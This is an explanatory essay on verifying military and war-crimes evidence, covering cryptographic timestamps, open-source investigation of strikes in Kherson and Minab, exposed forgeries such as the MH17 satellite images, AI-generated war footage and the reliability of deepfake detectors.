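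Digital signatures become harder to verify over time because the signer's certificate usually expires after a few years, and the signer may revoke it sooner if the key is stolen. A signature made while the certificate was valid is still genuine after the certificate expires, but a court then needs evidence of when the signer made it. A timestamp authority can supply this evidence by receiving a hash, adding the time and signing both. Borene and colleagues recommend such timestamps for highly sensitive evidence.

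The authority's own certificate will also expire, and its signature method may be broken. A large enough quantum computer could work out the secret keys used for RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the most widely used methods. NIST, the American standards agency, has proposed to stop allowing them after 2035. Hash functions are much less vulnerable to quantum computers. The best known quantum method would reduce the work of finding an input with a given SHA-256 hash from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still far too many to be practical.

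No public attack breaks SHA-256, and indirect evidence suggests that the weaknesses AI companies reported in 2026 don't affect it either. This evidence is that the companies say the newer signature standards are unaffected, and one of these, SLH-DSA, can be built from SHA-256. An archive that holds signatures made with P-256, the elliptic-curve method that Chrome is dropping, should get new timestamps for them soon.

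An archive can renew a timestamp by getting a newer one that covers it. Suppose an authority timestamps the minibus log in 2026 with a certificate that runs until 2036. In 2035 the archive gets a new timestamp, made with a stronger signature method, that covers the old one. At a trial in 2046, an expert checks the newer timestamp first. It shows that the older one already existed in 2035, when nobody could yet forge it, and the older one shows that the log existed in 2026. The archive has to renew the timestamp before the old method fails, because after that a forger could have made the older timestamp.

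If the hash function itself is weakening, a new signature around the old hash is not enough. The archive has to go back to the log and compute

h′ = H′(log ‖ old timestamps)

where H′ is a newer hash function, and have an authority timestamp h′. A standard called Evidence Record Syntax, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2007, sets out both kinds of renewal.

The second kind of renewal requires the complete log. If the army keeps the log and an outside witness holds only a 32-byte hash, the witness can renew the timestamp but cannot compute a new hash of the log. The army would have to either cooperate, perhaps decades after the strike, or give the witness an encrypted copy of the log at the start. The witness could easily renew hashes of the encrypted copy, but somebody would also have to keep the decryption key.

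Some blockchains protect old records better than others. To rewrite an old Bitcoin entry, an attacker would have to repeat all the computing work done since, and breaking the signature method would not greatly reduce that work. Many newer blockchains depend on signatures from the network's members, so a forger who could break those signatures might write a plausible false history. Identifying the real history would then depend mainly on whether someone had kept independent copies of it.

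## How do outside investigators test a military account?

Outside investigators can use hashes and timestamps to check a record only if they receive it. After the minibus strike, the army might release only a statement that an operator approved an attack on a truck. Investigators would have to test that statement against material the army does not control, such as phone videos, satellite images, wreckage and witness accounts. Journalists and lawyers call this work open-source investigation when it relies on publicly available material.

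### The Berkeley Protocol

The main standard for such work is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), which the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) developed with the University of California, Berkeley. It does not bind any court. The *Berkeley Protocol* warns that material cannot reliably establish facts if investigators collected or preserved it by unsound methods. It also distinguishes crime-based evidence, which concerns what happened, from linkage evidence, which connects a crime to the people responsible. Online videos usually work better as crime-based evidence, because a video of an explosion seldom shows who ordered the attack.

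The *Berkeley Protocol* divides an investigation into six stages. It starts with online inquiry, the search for relevant material. In the preliminary assessment, investigators decide whether an item is relevant and credible enough to save. Collection means capturing it, and preservation means keeping it unaltered and easy to find. In verification, they test whether the item is what it appears to be. In the last stage, investigative analysis, they work out what the verified items mean together and what is still missing, and they often return to searching as a result.

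### From a post to a place and a time

Suppose an investigator finds a villager's video of the minibus strike on a news channel's page. The investigator would first look for the original post by searching for earlier copies of individual frames. The first upload is often longer and sharper than later ones. The account that posted it may also lead to the person who filmed it, and ICC judges want to know the source. If a copy was online before the strike, the video shows a different event.

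Users and platforms delete posts, so investigators should immediately save the page, its URL, the video file, the comments and the time of capture. They should also compute a SHA-256 hash of the video file.

Geolocation means working out where someone took a picture. Investigators list fixed features, such as a bend in the road, a water tower or an unusual roof, and look for the same arrangement in satellite images. If a pylon stands exactly in front of a chimney in the frame, the camera must be on the line through both. A second pair of aligned objects gives another line, and the camera is where the two lines cross.

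Shadows give the time of day. If an upright object of height h casts a shadow of length s on level ground, the sun's height above the horizon is the angle α for which

tan α = h / s

The date and place then connect that angle to the time:

sin α = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos H

Here φ is the latitude, δ is the sun's angle north or south of the equator on that date, and H is the time from solar noon, at 15 degrees per hour. Suppose a 6-metre lamp post beside the minibus casts a 6-metre shadow, so the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. At 40 degrees north on the spring equinox, when δ is zero, H is about 22.6 degrees, or 90 minutes before or after solar noon. The shadow's direction shows whether it was morning or afternoon, because it points about 33 degrees west of north in the morning and 33 degrees east of north in the afternoon.

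If the shadow is 5% longer than the investigator measured, the estimated time changes by about 13 minutes. Investigators can therefore use shadows to detect a log with the wrong hour, but not to check whether an operator had half a second to look at a picture. Weather is even less precise, but it can rule out a date. A video showing wet roads and low cloud was not filmed on a day when the nearest weather station recorded clear skies.

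Weapons specialists identify a munition's type from its shape in flight, from engine parts and serial numbers in the wreckage, or from the damage it caused. The type identifies the attacker only if just one side has that weapon.

Finally, a second investigator should repeat the work from the archived file without seeing the first investigator's answers. If the second investigator already knows which street to look for, their agreement is weak evidence that the first was right.

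### Drone attacks in Kherson

*They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the United Nations' Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, covers drone strikes on civilians in Kherson city and 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of the Dnipro River in southern Ukraine. The commission interviewed 91 people, including victims, witnesses, medical staff and local officials. It examined more than 600 text posts on Telegram and more than 300 public videos of attacks, 124 of which it geolocated. It also collected death certificates and medical reports.

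The most useful videos came from Russian Telegram channels, which had published footage that, in the commission's view, could only have come from the attackers' original drone feeds. A prosecutor would normally struggle to get such sensor records. The investigators identified people in the videos and interviewed them. One, a 33-year-old man, said he hid under a tree from a drone in January 2025 and jumped aside just before it dropped an explosive, which injured his leg in five places. A channel had posted the drone's video of the attack. Such a match between a victim's account and the attacker's video is strong evidence that the video is genuine.

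The drones also hit minibuses. One woman suffered broken bones when an explosive landed nearby as she was stepping into a minibus, and another resident reported that a strike on a minibus killed her friend. Telegram posts with footage of attacks on public transport often carried the text "Any transport in the red zone will be considered a legitimate target". The video shows what the operator could see and the caption is evidence of what the people behind the attack intended, so together they come close to proving the mental element of a war crime.

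The commission combined several kinds of evidence to attribute the attacks. Residents saw or heard the drones come from the Russian-held far bank. The channels credited drone units of Russia's 18th Combined Arms Army and its "Dnepr" Group of Forces. The commission confirmed that both formations operated in the province and identified some of their commanders. The on-screen displays in many videos matched those of drones made by the Chinese company DJI, but both armies use DJI drones, so the displays could not identify the attacker.

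The commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians and the crime against humanity of murder. It also found that publishing videos of people being killed and injured was a war crime, an outrage upon personal dignity. Ukrainian prosecutors had counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured by drones in two districts between June 2024 and 10 March 2025. In May 2025 the commission said that the attacks might also amount to forcible transfer, the crime of driving people from their homes. By October it had concluded that they did, and had extended the area it considered affected to more than 300 kilometres, according to UN News (2025).

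Russia does not recognise the commission and answered none of its questions about the drone attacks. Russian officials deny that their forces target civilians and accuse Ukrainian forces of drone attacks on civilians in the same province. The commission investigated that accusation but could not corroborate it because Russia provided neither information nor access.

The channels chose what to publish, so their videos cannot show how often an operator recognised a civilian and held back. Captions can also be boasts. In one post, a channel claimed that a 23-year-old cyclist had been "eliminated with precision", although it also described her as injured and she later spoke to the investigators. The finding, however, is based on hundreds of videos over many months, posted with threats of more attacks. A single strike on a bus might be a mistake, but a pattern like this is very hard to explain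 that way. Convicting a particular pilot would require more evidence, because the public evidence mostly connects the attacks to units rather than individuals.

### The school at Minab

In Kherson, the attackers' side published its own footage. Outside investigators had no such footage of the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Missiles hit the school, which stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran.

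Human Rights Watch (2026) published an analysis a week later, before either attacking country had accepted responsibility. Its researchers could not safely speak to witnesses because Iran's internet traffic had fallen by 98%. They worked from 14 videos and photographs of the aftermath, four more from the funerals, about 40 public satellite images covering 25 years, and newer commercial satellite images. A satellite photographed the school intact at 10:23, and the first video of the attack was online by 11:47. The strike therefore happened in those 84 minutes, which fits the Iranian officials' time of about 10:45.

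Older images showed that between February and September 2016, somebody had built a wall between the school and the compound, opened a separate entrance to the street and removed two watchtowers. By August 2017 the yard had the markings of a football pitch. Anyone with recent satellite images could have noticed these changes years before the strike.

Human Rights Watch counted at least eight, and probably ten, structures that munitions had struck directly. Several roofs had small round entry holes. Stray missiles would not hit so many buildings directly, so the researchers concluded that the attackers had used accurate guided weapons. This is evidence against President Trump's early suggestion that Iran's own munitions had hit the school because they are so inaccurate.

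The evidence of who fired came from a short video of a missile hitting the compound. NPR's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) reports that Bellingcat, an open-source research group, was the first to geolocate it. NPR traced the camera to a building site across the street and matched details such as the sign at a clinic's entrance. Frankel reported that the Associated Press repeated the geolocation using a flat-roofed building, power lines and vehicles. Bellingcat's Trevor Ball identified the missile as a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States is known to have in this war.

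NPR also judged the video authentic because AI-generated videos typically lack the details of a specific, little-known place. That reasoning will become unreliable, since a forger can give a video generator photographs of the place. Satellite images of the damage were better evidence that the video was real, because someone faking the video could not have altered them.

Smoke was already rising near the school when the missile in the video struck another building, so the footage linked the United States to the compound more firmly than to the school. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* strengthened the link to the school with two more videos, one of which shows the area around it under attack. Iran's foreign ministry had released both, and Iran is a party to the war, so Bellingcat geolocated and verified them itself. Its analysis of the sunlight in the videos suggested that the attack came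 in two waves. According to MiGFlug's *Two Waves Over Minab*, the waves were about an hour apart, and one video shows roughly ten missiles in 50 seconds. If the second wave hit the school, a court would want to know what American analysts had seen after the first.

In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the number of munitions that hit the school was still unknown and that there was no complete list of the dead.

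The published death tolls differ considerably. Iranian state media gave 168 by 4 March. Human Rights Watch could not verify that figure, but its researchers had 82 names, at least 63 of them apparently children's. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, put the toll at 175 or more, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put it at about 180. KEYT cited Iranian state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, so 168 has been reported both as the total and as the number of children. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's final count as 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission put the toll at more than 150, including about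 120 children. The two later figures agree well, although the mission may have relied partly on the prosecutor's.

### The official inquiry and the role of AI

The American military's findings have emerged mainly through leaks. In March, The Washington Post (2026) confirmed a New York Times report that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault, probably because of outdated targeting information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a later Los Angeles Times account of how this happened. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. Others later reviewed the building several times without updating the entry.

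In October, Bloomberg reported that the nearly finished inquiry also blamed an overreliance on AI, and that the Pentagon would hold the report until after the 3 November elections. Crust News, an outlet hostile to the administration, relayed Bloomberg's report. The Pentagon is not known to have released the inquiry's report. In September, the United Nations mission had found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States committed a war crime through indiscriminate attacks, including the one on the school. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

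The AI's role is much less clear. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and suggested which unit should strike which target. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed the school strike on people who had worked from old information.

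All of these accounts could be partly true. An outdated database entry may have gone into Maven, the software may have ranked the site highly, and a reviewer may have trusted the ranking. "Overreliance on AI" could mean that software proposed the school as a target, or that people relied on software to check targets. Satellite images cannot show which of these happened, because the crater looks the same however the coordinates got onto the list. The missile's own log would not help much either, because a Tomahawk flies to coordinates it has been given, and even a perfect log might show only that it reached them. To settle this, investigators would need records of what Maven received and produced about that building and who reviewed it. It is uncertain whether anybody kept such records.

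### Can outsiders tell that a weapon acted alone?

The uncertainty about AI at Minab concerned the planning of the strike, but with an autonomous weapon it extends to the last seconds of the flight, as in the dispute over the Kargu-2 drones in Libya. According to the United Nations report quoted in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025), a Kargu-2 "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. Ismail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence industry agency, denied that the drone had been used this way but acknowledged that Turkish systems could field the technology.

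The report's wording is ambiguous. "Remotely engaged" suggests that a person was controlling the drones, and the remark about attacks without a data connection may describe only what the drones could do. Nobody has published a log of the attack or a recording of the radio traffic around it, so the dispute is likely to remain unresolved.

Arms inspectors usually look for factories and special materials, which is little help when autonomy may be only a software setting. Kallenborn thinks investigators could do better in future by looking for signs of autonomy during and after combat. One sign is a drone that reacts faster than any human could. Another is a large swarm that adapts to events, since people could hardly steer hundreds of drones at once. However, drones on pre-programmed routes can look similar.

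Investigators can also take apart drones that have crashed. Kallenborn would count it as strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously if it has no means of receiving commands, and as strong evidence that it lacks the ability if it has no chip designed for AI. Finding such a chip proves little, because a drone may use one only to track a target that a person has chosen. Kallenborn accepts that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and would also use intercepted orders and the army's published doctrine as evidence.

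These signs are useful, but most of them show what a drone can do or how it flew, while the legal definition depends on who selected the target. A munition that corrects its course in a hundredth of a second is clearly steering itself, but an operator may still have picked out the vehicle 10 seconds earlier, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous. Radio silence is ambiguous for the same reason. It is also misleading for the fibre-optic drones that both sides use in Ukraine, because their pilots keep full control through a trailing cable. An examiner who found no antenna would also have to look for a cable connection.

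The lack of an AI chip is also weaker evidence against autonomy than Kallenborn suggests, because an ordinary processor can run a crude detection program. He notes that a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built paintball guns that aim and fire by themselves. In the minibus case, outsiders might prove that the munition was able to choose its own target, but probably not that it did so.

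### Checking the minibus log by its predictions

If the army releases the log, outsiders can test it even without a digital signature or a hash. An entry that gives a place, a time and a heading implies other facts, and people the army does not control may have recorded some of them. For example, the log might put the impact on the road beside a lamp post, 90 minutes before solar noon on the equinox, after a six-second dive due north at 50 metres a second.

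| Log entry | What should also be true | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Place of impact | The blast reaches a phone 686 metres away two seconds after the flash | A villager's video with sound |
| Time of impact | The lamp post's shadow is 6 metres long and points about 33 degrees west of north | Any video of the road |
| Heading | The munition hits the south-facing side of the vehicle | Photographs of the wreck |
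| Six-second dive | The engine noise changes about 5.1 seconds before the explosion | A phone or security camera close to the road |
| "Truck, 0.91" | The wreck has a truck's chassis and cargo bed | Photographs, witnesses, hospital records |

The first row uses the speed of sound at 20°C, about 343 metres a second. Sound travels more slowly in colder air, so an investigator who used that figure when the air was at 0°C would misplace the impact by about 24 metres. Even with that error, the investigator could tell one street from the next, provided they had geolocated the phone.

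The dive is the most interesting test because its timing can show whether the munition attacked before the operator approved. In the army's account, the munition starts its dive 300 metres from the vehicle. The sound takes 0.9 seconds to travel that distance, so a phone near the road should record the change in engine noise 5.1 seconds before the blast. If the phone instead records the change 8.5 seconds before the blast, the dive must have begun about 10 seconds before impact, assuming the same speed. According to the log, the first image reached the operator 6.5 seconds before impact and the approval came half a second later. The munition would therefore have begun its attack before the operator had seen the vehicle, which would cast serious doubt on the army's account.

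Analyzing the sound of a munition's dive takes some luck, because somebody has to be recording before the explosion. Most people start filming afterwards, and many security cameras have no microphone. The investigator would also need to know how the munition normally sounds in a dive, ideally from a recording of the same model.

Outside evidence can refute a log more decisively than it can confirm one. If every prediction drawn from the log holds, the log is probably right about the flight, but villagers can't film the operator's screen or the approval of the strike. An army could also write a false log to fit the videos already online. Investigators can guard against this by holding back some of their footage until the army has handed over its complete log, or at least a hash of it. The drawback is that this delays publication. At Minab, early publication undermined the claim that Iran had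 hit the school, while the Pentagon was saying only that it was investigating. A reasonable compromise would be to publish enough to show who was hit and hold back a recording or two that the army does not know about.

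## How have war records been faked, and how were the fakes exposed?

Most of the faked war records that investigators have exposed took little skill to make. Someone gave a genuine picture a false date or place, or staged a scene and filmed it. The recording device signs a sealed log, and an outside witness receives the log's hash at the time. Such a log would have exposed some of these fakes within hours but made no difference to others.

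### The grave at Gossi

On 19 April 2022, French forces handed their base at Gossi, in northern Mali, to the Malian army. Soon afterwards, a Twitter account in the name of Dia Diarra, supposedly a former soldier, posted blurred images of corpses in sand. According to AFP's *France says Russians staged French 'atrocity' in Mali* (2022), the post said the French had left the bodies behind.

France replied with video from one of its drones. The Los Angeles Times' *French accuse Russian mercenaries of staging burials in Mali* (2022) describes about 10 soldiers covering roughly a dozen bodies with sand, 2.5 miles east of the base, on the morning of 21 April. One of them appears to be filming. A confidential French report, quoted in The Week's *France says it has evidence Russia tried to frame it*, said a sensor had detected about a dozen white men at the site on the day of the handover, along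 with a Malian army detachment unloading equipment. It said the men probably belonged to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company.

The test was to compare the two records. If the French video is genuine and correctly dated, the burial took place after French troops had left, and someone filmed it to show other people.

Mali did not accept this. On 22 April its army announced that it had found a grave near the camp with bodies in "a state of advanced putrefaction", according to AFP's *Mali army says uncovered mass grave near former French base* (2022). Their condition would suggest that the people died before the handover, but not who killed them or put them there. Mali also opened an inquiry and accused France of spying, saying that a French drone had flown over the base illegally on 20 April, as *Mali accuses France of spying after video of mass grave* reports. This supports the French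 claim to have had a drone in the area, although the published video is dated a day later.

The French video is persuasive, but France was the accused party. The identification of the men as Wagner fighters also came from the French military, partly from an officer who would not be named. CSIS's *Massacres, Executions, and Falsified Graves* treats the staging as established, but it relies on the material that France released, so it is not an independent source.

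A sealed log would have helped France. A hash deposited that morning would have ruled out later editing, and signed position data would have tied the video to the burial site. If France had also released footage of the whole flight, outsiders could have looked for the vehicle that brought the bodies. But no drone log could show who employed the men or who had killed the people they were burying. A neutral pathologist with access to the grave could have done more to establish who killed them.

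### A video game presented as drone footage

On 14 November 2017, the Russian defence ministry announced "irrefutable evidence" that the United States was protecting Islamic State fighters. It said Russian drones had filmed the group's convoys escaping along the Iraqi-Syrian border on 9 November while American forces refused to attack them. The Moscow Times reported that the ministry attached four screenshots.

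One of the images that the Russian Ministry of Defence published as evidence came from a promotional video for *AC-130 Gunship Simulator*, a phone game that imitates the view through a gunship's sensor. Bellingcat's *The Russian Ministry of Defence Publishes Screenshots of Computer Games as Evidence* (2017) put the ministry's image next to one from the video, and they matched. The ministry's cropped image still included part of a caption saying that this was "development footage". Twitter users and the Conflict Intelligence Team, a group that monitors the Russian military, traced the other images to earlier videos filmed in Iraq in 2016, including one of the Iraqi air force bombing Islamic State near Fallujah.

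The ministry began removing the posts and said it was examining why a civilian employee had attached the wrong pictures, according to Gizmodo Australia. Russian state television had already broadcast the pictures. The mistake may have been genuine, but it means nobody had checked the pictures against the drones' own files before calling them irrefutable. Earlier that year, viewers had noticed that a video President Putin presented to the film-maker Oliver Stone as showing Russian forces in Syria was old footage of American forces in Afghanistan. The Kremlin said the defence ministry had supplied the video, so Putin may not have known it was false.

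Bellingcat's Christiaan Triebert told Poynter (2018) that people use video games to fake war footage because games are an easy way to make a video that looks cool. Games imitate military sensor footage particularly well because the real footage is often grainy, colourless and short of detail.

A sealed log would have settled this case almost immediately. The ministry could not have met a request for the original file, because the game image had no drone's signature, no position and no hash from 9 November. However, a ministry that posts pictures on Twitter does not have to answer such a request.

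### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 298 people on board died. Four days later, the Russian defence ministry blamed Ukraine. It showed satellite images of what it said were Ukrainian launchers for Buk surface-to-air missiles, and said radar had detected a Ukrainian fighter jet near the airliner.

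Bellingcat concluded in 2015 that Russia's MH17 satellite images dated from June, not July, and had been edited (DutchNews, *Russian MH17 satellite images are fake*, 2015). It based the claim of editing on error level analysis, which resaves an image and looks for areas that change more than others. Image specialists criticised this at the time because ordinary differences in texture can produce the same pattern. The finding about dates has held up better, and a Dutch-led international team of investigators also found that the images did not come from the dates Russia had given.

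The investigators asked Russia for the original images and the raw radar data in October 2014. The European Court of Human Rights found in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025) that Russia never supplied the original images, and that the readable radar data arrived only in August 2017 and was incomplete. According to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation of satellite data*, Russia sent low-resolution copies of the images. In March 2020, Russia said it had not kept the image of Zaroshchenske, where its state-owned missile manufacturer said the missile was launched.

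A Dutch document published by Open Nieuwsbank (2017) explains that air traffic agencies commonly exchange radar data in a standard format called ASTERIX, which experts can reliably check for errors and manipulation. They cannot check a televised picture of a radar screen in the same way.

The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) records the judges' finding that a Buk missile fired from a field near Pervomaiskyi, in separatist territory, hit the aircraft. The judges convicted three men in their absence, including Igor Girkin, and acquitted a fourth, Oleg Pulatov. They said that the Russian authorities' evidence had "repeatedly turned out to be forged or revealed clear signs of tampering".

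Those forgeries also weakened other evidence that the court might have accepted. Almaz-Antey, the state-owned company that makes the Buk, had calculated that the missile came from near Zaroshchenske. The judges accepted that the company knew its own missile, but it had ties to a government that had offered false evidence, and it was under sanctions because of the crash. So they required it to explain its findings in a way that others could verify. Dutch and Belgian experts found its methods opaque, and the court gave the findings no weight. An army engineer who vouched for the minibus log could expect similar treatment. That seems fair, since the engineer could still persuade the court by showing the calculations.

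Outside court, some of the accused and others also suggested that someone had tampered with the prosecution's images and recordings. The Dutch investigators responded by examining each kind of record separately and then comparing them.

A resident of Torez photographed the missile's smoke trail from a balcony and gave investigators the camera and memory card. In the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Closing speech of the Public Prosecution Service day 2 (21 December 2021)*, prosecutors said the photo files were in consecutive order, timed at 16:25:41 and 16:25:48, and that forensic examiners found no sign of manipulation. The Dutch weather institute verified the time. The landscape in the photographs showed the direction of the trail, and two photographs from another town gave a second direction. Lines drawn in those directions crossed slightly west of Pervomaiskyi.

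In intercepted calls, the callers described a Buk on its way there, and phone mast records showed their phones moving along the same route as the launcher in photographs and videos. One video from 17 July showed four missiles on the launcher. By the next morning, when the launcher was in Luhansk, one was missing. The judges thought it "inconceivable" that anyone could have fabricated so much evidence of so many kinds so quickly without leaving a trace.

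The Dutch Public Prosecution Service (2020) said that nobody could meaningfully investigate a claim that all the intercepted calls were false, but that audio experts could test a specific claim, such as one about an odd noise in a particular call. Pulatov argued instead that the calls were authentic but their content was unreliable, because the speakers had meant to mislead the enemy about having a working Buk. The judges rejected this because the other evidence showed that the launcher was there and had fired.

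Russia's foreign ministry objected that Ukraine had refused to provide radar data and that the United States had withheld its satellite images, according to Sputnik (2022). The complaint about the United States is reasonable, because it gave the investigators only a written statement that it had detected a launch about six kilometres south of the town of Snizhne. It let one Dutch prosecutor see some of the classified material behind the statement, but not all of the underlying data. However, the judges did not include the American detection when they summed up their main evidence for the missile and launch site, so their finding did not depend on it.

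If Russia had sealed each satellite image by lodging a hash of it on the day it was taken, a picture from June could not have passed as one from July. The launcher's own log, if it kept one, might have shown who gave the order to fire and why. The judges could not establish either, though they inferred that the crew had mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. The separatists had quickly sent the launcher back to Russia, so a log stored only on board would have gone with it.

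### The flight file from Valdai

The closest known case to a disputed weapon log dates from 29 December 2025, when Russia accused Ukraine of sending 91 long-range drones to attack President Putin's residence at Valdai, in the Novgorod region. Ukraine denied it. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that an American official told the Wall Street Journal the CIA had assessed that the drones' target was a military site elsewhere in the region.

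After that report appeared, Russia said it had extracted and decoded a file from a drone it had shot down, and that the file showed the residence as the target, according to The Jerusalem Post. On 1 January 2026, the head of Russian military intelligence handed an American military attaché what he said was the part of the drone that held the data. The Kyiv Independent described the part as the drone's controller and said decoded routing data came with it.

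A few days later, President Trump told reporters that "we don't believe that happened, now that we have been able to check" (Choy, 2026). He did not say whether the check had included the controller. The American conclusion is evidence against Russia's account of the attack, but it doesn't prove that the file was forged. Somebody could have invented the file, written false coordinates onto a genuine controller, or misread a genuine file. A route file is also only a plan, so it cannot show where the drone flew.

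A sealed record could have distinguished between these possibilities. If Ukraine had deposited a hash of every drone's mission file before launch, American examiners could have compared the raw file on the controller with those hashes. If none matched, either Ukraine had not loaded the file or somebody had changed it since. If one matched, Ukraine could hardly have disowned the file. Each file would need a long random number added before hashing, because otherwise an enemy who obtained the hashes could work out a drone's target by hashing mission files for likely targets until one matched.

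There is no publicly known case of investigators proving that anyone forged a weapon's internal log. This is only weak evidence that such forgery is uncommon, because armies rarely release these logs and outsiders have had few chances to test them.

### AI-generated strikes

Forgers can now generate war videos with AI, whereas until recently they needed old footage or a suitable video game. After the American and Israeli attack on Iran began in February 2026, AI-generated war videos and altered pictures drew hundreds of millions of views within about ten days, according to Çıtak (2026). One of the fake videos, which showed missiles hitting Tel Aviv, appeared in more than 300 posts.

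In the clearest case of altered imagery offered as evidence of an attack, the *Tehran Times*, a newspaper affiliated with the Iranian state, published a satellite image that supposedly showed damage to an American radar site in Qatar. TechBriefly (2026), relaying work by BBC Verify, reports that two tests exposed it. Google's SynthID tool detected an invisible watermark that Google's AI products put in their images. Investigators also identified the original, a genuine satellite picture of an American naval base in Bahrain from February 2025. The second test is easier for a court to follow because anyone can compare the two pictures. If the satellite company had signed its image, investigators could also have checked the published version against that signature.

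Fakes can also depict real attacks, so exposing one doesn't show that the attack did not happen. Iran fired missiles at an American airbase in Qatar in June 2025, but Full Fact's *AI-generated video shared with claims it shows Iran attack on US airbase* found that a video of the attack was fake. The smoke was strangely well lit, and the explosions produced no shockwave. A week after the strike on the school at Minab, Atkinson (2026), in *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation*, identified a picture of wrapped bodies after a strike on an Iranian school as fake because it contained duplicated details.

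A video can also be partly genuine. Misbar's *Scenes Do Not Show Israeli Attack on Iranian Sites* (2025) examined a compilation presented as showing Israeli missiles striking Iranian bases. Only the third scene was real, and it came from Iranian television. An examiner who tested only that scene would have judged the whole video genuine.

Other fakes match an official claim, so they can look like corroboration. On 2 March 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had severely damaged the Israeli prime minister's office. A video that appeared to show missiles hitting the office circulated, and Tabassum found it was probably AI-generated. In the minibus case, a fake video of a truck exploding, supposedly filmed by a villager, could make a false log look accurate in the same way. None of these fakes is known to have reached a war crimes court.

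### The liar's dividend

In 2018, researchers coined the term "liar's dividend" for the ease of dismissing genuine records as fake. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) now considers it a standard feature of modern conflict. Its examples include attempts to dismiss Palestinian footage from Gaza as staged or manipulated. It also cites a 2021 warning by Sam Gregory, who heads the human rights group WITNESS, that authoritarian governments could dismiss genuine phone videos of state violence as deepfakes, including in Myanmar.

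A state can dismiss real evidence as fake even when no AI is involved. When the MH17 investigators asked Russia about a Buk launcher filmed on Russian territory in June 2014, Russia replied that the images were manipulated and that it therefore had no reason to answer. The European Court of Human Rights rejected that excuse because the evidence for the launcher's origin was overwhelming. The ICC similarly refused to presume Facebook material unreliable based on unsupported allegations.

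Experiments suggest that dismissing real evidence as fake sometimes works on the public. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, some followed by the politician's claim that the report was false. The denial won back support when the report was in writing but not when it was a video. They collected their data between 2020 and 2022, before convincing AI video was widely available, so video may offer less protection now. In an earlier British experiment, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick found that a deepfake was more likely to leave people uncertain than to deceive them, and an accused person often needs only to create uncertainty.

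People are also poor at spotting fakes. In 2024, Alexander Diel and colleagues combined the results of 56 papers and found that average accuracy was about 56%, not clearly better than guessing. Matthew Groh and colleagues found in 2022 that showing people a detection program's result improved their accuracy overall, but made it worse when the program was wrong.

There is less evidence about judges. The interviews with ICC judges described earlier were part of TRUE, a Swansea University research project on trust in user-generated evidence, but interviews cannot measure how often a judge would be fooled. Yvonne McDermott Rees, who leads the project, says in *How courts deal with deepfakes and AI?* (2026), a podcast episode by Asymmetrical Haircuts, that manipulation has always existed. The MH17 and gunship cases support her. But a forger can now make an original picture, so there may be no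 earlier copy to find.

A sealed log would make it harder for the army to dismiss its own records as fake, but the army could still call the villager's phone video a deepfake.

### How far can a court rely on detection tools?

Programs that detect fakes usually give a score. In June 2026, The Express Tribune's *Fact-check* (2026) reported that Hive Moderation, a commercial detector, had rated a video of Iranian soldiers firing at an American helicopter as 99.4% AI-generated. Like the confidence score a weapon logs when it classifies an object ("truck, 0.91"), this figure is not an error rate. To interpret it, a court needs to know how often the detector gives genuine videos of the same kind a score that high.

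Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, show how to turn error rates into evidence. If a test gives a positive result for 99% of the items it should and 1% of those it shouldn't, a positive result multiplies the odds by 99. This number is the likelihood ratio, Λ. For a detector that flags fakes, the chance that a flagged video is fake is

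Λp / (Λp + 1 − p)

where p is the chance that it was fake before anyone ran the detector. The table compares that detector with a weaker one that catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 20% of genuine videos.

| Chance of a fake before the test | After a flag from the 99% detector | After a flag from the 80% detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 80% |
| 10% | 92% | 31% |
| 1% | 50% | 4% |

If an investigator ran the 99% detector on an archive in which 1 video in 100 was fake, half of the videos it flagged would be genuine. The two researchers suggest that courts admit an item if the likelihood ratio in favour of its authenticity is at least 10. No court is known to have adopted this threshold. A single number could also give judges false confidence if the error rates behind it came from unsuitable tests.

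Deepfake detectors do much worse outside the laboratory. In 2025, Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested open-source detectors on deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024. Compared with older test sets, a standard measure of performance fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial detectors did better than the open-source ones, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Generators and detectors have both changed since, so these figures are only a rough guide to current tools.

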